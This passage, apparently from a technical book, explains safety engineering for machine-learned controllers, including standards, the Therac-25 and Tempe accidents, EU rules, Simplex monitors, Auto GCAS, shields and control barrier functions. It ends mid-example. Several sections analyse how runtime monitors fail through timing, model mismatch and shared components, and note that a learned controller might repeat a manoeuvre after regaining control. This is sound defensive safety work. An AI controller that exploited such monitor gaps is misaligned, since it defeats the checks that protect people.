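Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 assumes, as with the car's emergency brake, that the two failures are independent. IEC 61508 therefore lets the ordinary control system stay outside the safety rules only if it is separate from the protection system and independent of it. The plant's owner also may not claim that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. An owner who wants to claim a lower rate has to develop the control system itself as safety equipment.

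The limit matters especially for learned controllers, because without it a company could use good test results to argue that its controller almost never errs, and then fit a weaker protection system.

IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to process plants, requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent only to the extent that it does not compromise the protection system. It also requires an assessment of common-cause failures between the two. A device may serve both systems, even if its failure would create a situation the protection system has to handle, but only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

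That analysis has to catch parts that the control and protection systems share. Suppose half the pressure events on the vessel happen because the feed valve sticks open, and the owner uses the same valve for the emergency shutoff to save money. In those cases the protection system commands a valve that cannot move. The vessel then bursts about once in 20 years instead of once in a thousand. The second edition of the standard, from 2016, also requires a security risk assessment, because attackers can also target the protection system, as the TRITON malware did in 2017.

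### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that its predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks, which physically block unsafe actions, and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

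One person had written that software over several years, reusing some routines from older models. Leveson and Turner say that an important part in the accidents was played by race conditions, which are errors that occur when two tasks use the same memory and the result depends on which uses it first. A watchdog timer would probably have missed these errors, because the program started its tasks every tenth of a second and a race condition can produce a wrong setting without delaying any of them.

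In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any remaining ones from the calculation. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure. When users asked how much testing the software had received, AECL's quality assurance manager said 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the rule Ladkin gives, even 2,700 hours without a failure would support a claim of no better than one failure in 900 hours.

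The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison for the Therac-25, because investigators found related faults in its software after the Therac-25 accidents, but its interlocks had prevented any injuries. The interlocks had also kept anyone from recognising the faults. A good protection system can hide a bad controller in this way unless somebody records each time it acts and investigates why. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared some routines until a bug behind one of the accidents was found in the Therac-20.

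Canada's radiation protection authority asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks in November 1985, after two of the six overdoses and before the other four. AECL's eventual changes included a hardware circuit that, as Leveson and Turner describe it, detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. It works whether the cause is a hardware failure or a software error, even one nobody has found yet.

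Leveson and Turner caution that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors. Most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody thought to include. A separate protection system helps with these mistakes only if its own designers thought of the situation. Looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that where manufacturers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may look like the older Therac-20's interlocks on a diagram but have the same weakness as the Therac-25.

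### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's system was controlling the car, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

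Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it when Uber's own computer was driving, but not when a person was. Uber also kept its own system from braking hard in an emergency, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the operator to intervene.

According to the report, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking could handle. At the road's limit of 45 mph, a car with good brakes needs about 25 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.3 seconds at that speed. Full braking at any point in the first four seconds after detection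 would have stopped the car short of her. The sensors had supplied enough information that a simple rule, such as braking for any large object in the car's path, might have worked.

The operator was looking down, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. It also reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Both findings seem right. But a person who watches a machine that nearly always drives correctly will eventually stop watching, and Uber had removed the equipment that could have compensated for the lapse.

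According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that Volvo had designed its braking for a human driver and that the two companies' systems were not compatible at the time. Two computers that both command the brakes can interfere with each other. But emergency braking only adds braking, so the car could have obeyed whichever system commanded harder braking. This would have meant more false stops, which can themselves cause crashes, though the test cars could have driven more slowly until Uber had dealt with the false stops. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in most of the runs and hit her at a much lower speed in the others. Uber left Volvo's braking on when it returned to public roads.

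### Machine learning inside the protective function

In all these examples, a simple protective function guards against a more complicated system. Some manufacturers now put machine learning into the protective function itself, because simple protective devices can't tell things apart. A laser scanner on a forklift truck stops it for a person, but also for a pallet or a hanging sheet of plastic, and drivers who get tired of false stops look for ways to switch the scanner off. A camera with a trained network can make the truck brake for people and ignore pallets.

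The function now has the weakness it was meant to guard against, and may fail to recognise a worker who is crouching or carrying a large box. Testing can at least support claims at the lower safety integrity levels. By Ladkin's rule, about 300 demands without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the function fails on no more than 1 in 100 demands, and 3,000 support a claim of 1 in 1,000. But the test has to match the warehouse in its lighting and in people's clothing and posture, and the count starts again whenever someone retrains the network.

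The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, and has no method for approving a trained detector. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, presents the report as a first basis for the subject, but it gives only guidance and sets no requirements.

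Designers can reduce the problem by letting the learned part add stops but never prevent them. The forklift could keep its laser scanner, set to stop the truck for anything within two metres, and use the camera to brake earlier for people further away. If the network misses someone, the scanner still stops the truck when that person is within two metres. This gives up some of the benefit of the camera, since the truck will also stop for a pallet at that range. Two metres is also enough only if the truck is moving slowly.

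### European rules for learned safety components

The European Union's law for such a forklift is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots and other machinery but not ordinary road vehicles, so a car like the one in Tempe would fall under different rules.

The regulation requires an outside body to be involved in checking that certain categories of machinery meet the safety requirements. The strictest list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. Manufacturers may check products on a second list themselves, including ordinary devices for detecting people, if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

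It isn't clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stopped learning before it left the factory, as most do. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog with no official standing, argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. The ordinary meaning of the term suggests that it doesn't, since a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. If the narrower reading is right, a frozen person detector belongs on the second list, and its manufacturer would need outside assessment only where no official standard fully covers it. An unfamiliar input poses the same risk under either reading.

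The Machinery Regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and a fault in their hardware or logic must not create one either. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. Machines may not change their own safety settings in a dangerous way, including while they are learning, and those with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and space.

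Until this summer, machinery with AI safety components was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, which cover matters such as training data, human oversight and quality management. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where those rules do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a manufacturer whose system complies with the AI Act's official standards may presume that the system meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

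*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt every regulated product sector, arguing that a second layer of rules would duplicate the existing ones. Trade unions objected to the exemption for machinery. Writing in Social Europe in August 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation called the result a "two-year limbo" and warned that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't contain. The warning is fair, because nobody yet knows what the Commission will write. The limbo is a smaller loss than it sounds, though, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own duties for AI in other products to the same date in August 2028.

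The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave out systems such as a forklift's AI-supported emergency brake. The current text still seems to include such a brake, because it covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, as well as any component whose failure endangers people. It is less clear whether the definition covers learned primary controllers. According to the Omnibus's preamble, a system intended only for automation or convenience has no safety function, and the provider decides what a system is intended for. A controller that steers a two-tonne truck around a warehouse could still count because its failure endangers people, but a manufacturer has some room to argue otherwise.

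In the unions' example, a forklift's camera misses a worker, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. The Machinery Regulation will partly address this by requiring that machines with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and that the data remain available for a year. But the records serve only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives the driver and the workplace safety representative no right to see them.

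## Switching to a backup controller

When the shutoff valve on the chemical vessel closes, production stops until somebody restarts the plant, but a car can't stop in the road every time its learned controller makes a mistake. The Simplex architecture keeps the machine running by switching control to the backup controller. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

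The safety monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and connects either the primary or the backup controller to the actuators. The backup may be slower or clumsier than the primary, but engineers must be able to prove it safe. The machine stays safe whatever the primary controller outputs, as long as the backup, the monitor and the sensors all work.

### The recoverable set and the switching rule

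The monitor needs to know the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking only whether the machine's next state is safe is not enough, because by then it may be too late to stop.

The recoverable set depends on the backup controller. A backup that can steer around an obstacle can recover from more states than one that can only brake. Even the best possible backup is limited by the brakes and tyres. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe.

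The monitor allows a command only if every state it could produce before the next check remains recoverable. Otherwise, it switches to the backup.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², below the 8 m/s² of good brakes, to leave a margin for worse roads. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. In those 0.3 seconds, the primary controller may still be accelerating the car at up to 2 m/s².

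- During the delay, the car travels 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.09 metres.
- Its speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.3 = 20.6 metres per second.
- Braking from that speed takes 20.6²/(2 × 5) = 42.44 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch when the wall is about 48.5 metres away. If it waited until 40 metres, the car could hit the wall at 33 km/h. A monitor that allowed for the delay but assumed a steady speed would switch at 46 metres, and an accelerating car would still hit the wall at 18 km/h.

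A monitor that reads each command can let the primary controller stay in control past 48.5 metres if the command is to slow down. This works only if the motor carries out the command that the monitor read. The fixed limit of 48.5 metres works for any command, as long as the motor can't accelerate the car faster than 2 m/s².

### Computing the set

Basic physics is enough to compute the recoverable set for a car that only brakes. Most machines have more variables, so engineers usually compute the set with Lyapunov functions or reachability analysis.

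A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the state the backup controller aims for and positive everywhere else. While the backup is in control, the number keeps falling, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, so if it starts below some level, it stays below that level.

For example, suppose a delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. Let y be its sideways distance from the path in metres, and w its sideways speed in metres per second. The backup controller gives it a sideways acceleration of −y − w, which pushes it back towards the path and damps its motion. One Lyapunov function for this robot is V = 1.5y² + yw + w². Its rate of change is −y² − w², which is negative unless the robot is on the path and not drifting. If V starts at or below 1.25, it therefore stays at or below 1.25 under the backup controller. The states that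 meet this limit form an ellipse in which y is always between −1 and 1, so the monitor only has to calculate V and compare it with 1.25.

The ellipse leaves out some recoverable states, so the monitor will sometimes take over when it doesn't need to. If the robot is 0.5 metres from the path and drifting away at 0.9 metres per second, V is about 1.6 and the monitor will not allow this state, yet the backup controller would turn the robot round at about 0.83 metres.

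If a machine's equations are linear, as this robot's are, software can find a suitable backup controller and ellipse together. Mehmood and colleagues write that no direct method exists for machines with nonlinear equations, and that the lack of one has kept Simplex from wider use.

Reachability analysis calculates which states the machine could reach from a given starting region. The engineer takes a small box of states and computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the machine could be in a moment later under the backup controller, including the effects of wind or slopes. Repeating this produces a sequence of regions called a tube. If the tube stays within the safety limits and ends somewhere already proved safe, the backup controller can recover from every state in the box. If not, the engineer splits the box and tests the pieces. The computed regions have simple shapes, but the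 true sets of states are often curved, so each step adds some states the machine can't reach. Over a long prediction, this error can build up until the tube touches a safety limit that the machine would never reach.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches for a wheeled robot on a pavement. They first proved that an ellipse of states was safe, using a relative of Lyapunov's method that checks whether neighbouring trajectories draw together. They then used reachability analysis to add boxes of states from which the robot was certain to enter the ellipse. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each backup controller, so they did it in advance. The resulting monitor took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within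 a 50-millisecond control cycle.

Both methods prove facts about equations that a real machine never follows exactly. If the road is wet and the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, it can hit the wall at 33 km/h even though the monitor switched at 48.5 metres as planned.

### Several backup controllers

A single backup controller involves a trade-off between how many states it can recover from and how quickly it recovers. Jäger and colleagues gave the robot two backups. One had a target speed of 1 metre per second and could recover from more states, while the other had a target speed of 1.5 metres per second and usually recovered sooner. The monitor lets the primary controller continue as long as at least one backup could recover, and during a recovery it can switch to the faster backup once that is safe.

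They first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. In each of 1,000 runs per set-up, they reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, within the 1-metre limit. With both backups available, the robot strayed an average of 0.44 metres before the monitor switched to a backup, only a few centimetres more than with the slower backup alone (0.41) or the faster one alone (0.39).

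In this simulation, the monitor only needed to predict one control cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds. That was far too short on the real robot and in a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors. The table gives the furthest the robot strayed in any test on a circular path.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Realistic simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
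| 0.25 seconds | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

The real robot also drove tighter circles than the simulated one, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But the trouble has the same cause as in the car example. The equations left out wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond, so the monitor switched too late. Adding a backup also adds a switch that can go wrong. At 0.5 seconds, the real robot crossed the limit only when it had both backups, and Jäger and colleagues found that this happened when it switched directly to the faster one during a recovery.

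For their last test, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person, and set the prediction to 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, the monitor intervened about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Three successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that fails in 63% of runs. They chose 0.6 seconds based on the earlier trials, not the proof. They want to add wheel slip and motor delays to the equations so that the proof would supply the margin.

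### Checking plans instead of proving the backup

Black-Box Simplex, a design by Mehmood and colleagues, removes the need to prove that the backup controller is safe. The primary controller proposes a command, and the backup controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a safe state. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the machine safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If not, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

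This version of the car example has a check every 0.1 seconds and, for simplicity, brakes that respond at once. The car is 43 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the primary controller's command is to accelerate at 2 m/s². The backup controller's plan is to accelerate for one step and then brake until the car stops. This needs 42.8 metres, so the monitor accepts it. One step later, the car is 41 metres from the wall at 20.2 metres per second, and the primary controller requests the same acceleration again. Accelerating for another step and then braking would need 43.6 metres, so the monitor rejects the new plan and follows the rest of the stored one, which is to brake. The car stops about 19 centimetres from the wall.

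Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller outputs, if it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only plans that are safe for ever. At every step the machine has a safe plan stored, because the monitor only replaces one safe plan with another. It is easy to check that a plan for the car is safe for ever if it ends with the car stopped, because a stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is. If a controller hangs or a check takes too long, the monitor continues with the stored plan.

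The safety proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every plan, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem. Under this theorem, the primary controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. A poor backup controller can make the monitor intervene needlessly, though it can't make the machine unsafe.

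The researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 fighter jets steered by neural networks. Fifteen jets started around a circle, and each had to cross to the other side. With only the neural networks in control, two jets collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all of them crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. They circled one another like cars on a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to do this.

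Black-Box Simplex requires proof that the monitor and its model of the machine are correct, instead of proof that the backup controller is. Mehmood and colleagues point out that conventional control theory needs an accurate model too. Jäger and colleagues object that a small onboard computer may not finish the checks on time. The stored plan keeps the machine safe when that happens, but a car that keeps falling back on a plan to brake will make little progress.

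### Returning control

In early Simplex designs, the backup controller stayed in charge once it had taken over. That makes sense if the primary controller has broken down. But a learned controller may make one mistake and then drive well for hours, so designers want to be able to return control to it.

If a monitor returns control to the primary controller too readily, the two controllers alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the monitor switches to the backup 48.5 metres from the wall, but the car was not accelerating and its brakes respond at once. After 0.4 seconds, the car has slowed to 18 metres per second and is 40.9 metres from the wall. The switching distance at that speed is 40.1 metres, so a monitor that used the same limit for switching back would already have returned control. The primary controller might then accelerate again, and the monitor would switch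 to the backup again a moment later. The passengers would feel the car lurch, and the brakes would wear out sooner. A safety filter, which changes an unsafe command into a nearby safe one, can also chatter.

The usual remedy is to set a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away. Jäger and colleagues' monitor returns control only once the robot is well inside the ellipse around its path. Designers can also set a minimum time for the backup to stay in control.

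In a variant called Neural Simplex, the backup takes over when the learned controller proposes a command that could be unsafe. The system retrains the learned controller to make it less likely to repeat the mistake, and later returns control to it. Its designers tried it on a rover that drives to a target through a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically.

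Simplex can tolerate retraining during use because its safety argument does not rely on the learned controller's test record. However, the controller also learns the monitor's mistakes during retraining. For example, if the monitor keeps braking for harmless objects, the controller will learn to avoid those objects.

### Needless braking

The calculations so far are for a monitor that is given the wall's position. On a real car, the monitor has to detect the wall without relying on the learned detector, because otherwise it would share that detector's mistakes.

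Bansal, Sha and colleagues (2026) start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex. Its safety layer uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. This limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the algorithm would be certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high only within 40 metres. With the brakes and delays of the earlier example, the car could drive at just under 18 metres per second.

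Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop if the learned detector has missed an obstacle that looks dangerous. It doesn't detect lanes, so it also stops for some objects beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex, the new design, lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further to the side.

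Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unproved outputs from learned models. Bansal and colleagues argue that the layer may use such an output if it is independent of the function the layer guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They rule out any output that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because an error in that output could mislead both the detector and the layer meant to catch its mistakes.

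In simulation, researchers made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle, ten times for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned driver alone hit it every time, and both safety designs stopped every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, none of them hit it, but Perception Simplex finished the route only once in ten runs, compared with seven times for Synergistic Simplex. Synergistic Simplex can also alert the learned planner to an obstacle it missed, so that it can plan a way round. With these alerts, the car finished 29 of 39 routes in a separate simulator.

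The independence condition is weaker than it sounds, because in the main tests one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. An unfamiliar scene could therefore cause errors in both. Bansal and colleagues' formulas give the chance of unsafe driving when both errors occur. Suppose a lane error alone leads to unsafe driving half the time, a missed obstacle alone does so 80% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The chance of unsafe driving is then 90% with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex.

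Synergistic Simplex argues that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But in this design, a lane error that might otherwise only have made the car drift can also stop it from braking for an obstacle straight ahead. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it would not have covered the pedestrian crossing the road in Tempe.

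### Auto GCAS

The best evidence from regular use comes from fighter jets. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

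The calculation is similar to the one for the car. Gravity cancels about 1g of the pull, so a jet flying at 400 knots follows an upward curve with a radius of roughly 1,100 metres. From a 60-degree dive, it loses about 540 metres before it levels out, plus whatever it loses while rolling upright. According to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, Auto GCAS waits until the last instant to act. Fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them.

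Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters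 of all F-16 pilot deaths.

These figures come from the system's developers, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Twelve successes in a row would show only, at 95% confidence, that it fails fewer than 22% of the times it is needed. An AFRL expert made a stronger claim, that the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16 models that carry it, which implies that failures are rare.

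Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, not a learned controller. The switching logic would be the same for either, but the demands on it would differ. Pilots have needed Auto GCAS about once a year across a fleet of more than 600 jets, and an unconscious pilot doesn't resist the recovery. A learned controller might trigger it much more often and in positions that no pilot would get into. It might also begin the same dive again as soon as it regained control.

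Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment in the aircraft. In January 2026, an F-16 without the system disappeared off Taiwan's east coast. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the Taiwanese pilot had said his mission computer was malfunctioning and he couldn't see his flight path or determine his altitude. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), a former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer and can't act if that has failed.

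More aircraft are getting Auto GCAS. The F-35 has had it since 2019, Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the navy will install it on two types of carrier jet. A related system that also prevents mid-air collisions passed its flight tests in 2017, but AFRL says the system still lacked a data link suitable for regular use, which would let the jets share their positions. Real F-16s flying the simulated roundabout would need a similar link.

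### ASTM F3269

Aircraft makers who want to use this kind of design with a learned controller can follow F3269, a standard from ASTM International. ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, and widened it in 2021 to cover other aircraft. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a function that the maker can't verify by the usual methods, and what evidence to give an aviation authority.

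The standard's "complex function" corresponds to the primary controller. An input manager checks incoming data before the safety monitor uses it. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching a limit, a switch transfers control to a recovery function. There may be several recovery functions for different dangers. The maker must develop the parts around the complex function as rigorously as the hazard requires, but the complex function can have a lower level of assurance.

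F3269 doesn't give the recoverable set for any particular aircraft. The maker has to work out how early the monitor must switch and show that the recovery function works from every state in which it might take over. Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval, which remains up to the authority.

### Machines without an easy safe state

Every backup controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to, and that state is harder to find for an aircraft than for a car. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing place, and that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross, which gives people time to step in.

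Auto GCAS can be simple because it has to work for only a few seconds. It points the jet away from the ground and relies on the pilot to wake up and fly home. On an aircraft without a pilot, the backup controller would have to navigate, deal with wind and find a runway. It would need many of the same sensors as the primary controller, and proving it safe would be much harder.

Designers can divide the work among several backup controllers, so that one pulls an aircraft up, another keeps it circling and a third lands it. Each has to leave the aircraft in a state from which the next can take over. Similarly, an artificial pancreas can stop the insulin to guard against an overdose, but a patient who makes no insulin will become dangerously ill without it, so the device also has to alert somebody in time.

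## Correcting unsafe commands

Switching to a backup controller discards the primary controller's whole command, even if only part of it is dangerous. A car that is steering well but going slightly too fast doesn't need an emergency stop. A safety filter leaves the primary controller in control and replaces each unsafe command with a similar safe one, such as gentle braking instead of acceleration.

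For a machine that chooses from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, engineers can work out in advance which are safe in each situation. They call the resulting filter a shield. For a command that can take any value in a range, such as a car's acceleration, they often use a control barrier function, which sets a limit that tightens as danger gets closer.

### Shields

Shields for learned controllers come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It learns that an action is bad by trying it, which is harmless in a video game but not in a chemical plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield that blocks dangerous actions both during and after training.

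One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water leaves it at up to 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The controller operates the valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

An engineer first writes these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) means the level always stays below 100 litres. With one-second steps, G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) means that whenever the valve goes from open to closed, it stays closed for two more steps. The engineer also supplies a simple model of the tank, here the ranges of inflow and outflow.

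A program then turns the rules and the model into a game between the controller and its environment. At each step, the environment picks any change in the water level that the model allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if it breaks a rule. The program works backwards from the losing positions, marking every position from which the environment can force a loss, until it finds no more. The remaining positions form the winning region, which corresponds to the recoverable set in Simplex. The shield allows an action only if every possible result stays in this region.

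The tank's game has 602 positions, and its outcome is easy to check by hand. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so the shield won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds. In that time up to 3 litres could flow out and none flow in, so the shield won't close it when the tank holds less than 4 litres.

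Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the controller never breaks a rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, and that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Neither proof covers an environment outside the model. If a cracked pipe let out 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to close with 5 litres in the tank, and the tank would run dry in less than two seconds.

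A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the controller's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a finished controller that nobody can modify. But a controller that trains behind such a shield may never learn to avoid dangerous actions. If the training program credits the controller's unsafe choice with the reward that the replacement action earned, unsafe choices can become normal behaviour, and the shield then has to stay on permanently.

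All the 2017 experiments were simulations. In one, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block without hitting the walls. A shield that took two seconds to compute prevented every crash and made the network learn faster, whereas the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the player's performance. The learned player received only the screen image, while the shield got its data directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would need oxygen and depth gauges, and a faulty gauge would give it wrong information.

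Later researchers have worked on uncertain environments and larger problems. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes probabilistic shields, which block an action if it would leave too low a chance of keeping to the rule. One team used this technique to enforce 43 safety properties across 31 Atari games, and the survey describes the resulting players as the safest then available. But a machine that accepts an independent 0.1% risk of a violation at each of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one violation. The Atari shields also checked only a limited number of steps ahead, so they could detect some dangers too late.

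A full shield has to store the safety of every action in every state the machine can reach, which is impractical for a large environment. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that analyses only the next few steps, in the time between two decisions. This analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits a machine that can pause until it finishes, but not a car in traffic. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) continues the work on shields that need fewer computing resources.

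### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, usually written h, assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set a condition on how fast h may fall. In its simplest form, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

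where γ is a positive rate constant that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Even if h always falls as fast as the condition allows, it shrinks exponentially, as e^(−γt), and never becomes negative.

Some earlier methods did not let h fall at all, so a car could never approach a wall. Others applied a condition only at the boundary of the safe states, so the filter acts abruptly and can cause chattering. The condition above lets the car approach but slows it gradually.

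At each moment, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller requested. It does this by minimising the squared difference between the two commands, subject to the condition on h and the limits of the actuators. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of the same mathematical form that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on model cars. With only one condition and no actuator limits, the answer is a simple formula, as *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains.

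For the car driving towards a wall, a suitable h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, or h = D − v²/2b, where b is the hardest braking available. The distance D alone wouldn't work, because it shrinks at the car's current speed whatever acceleration the controller chooses at that instant, so the condition would place no limit on the command. Suppose the wall is 50 metres away, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, b is 5 m/s² and the brakes respond at once.

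- The stopping distance is 40 metres, as before, so h is 10 metres.
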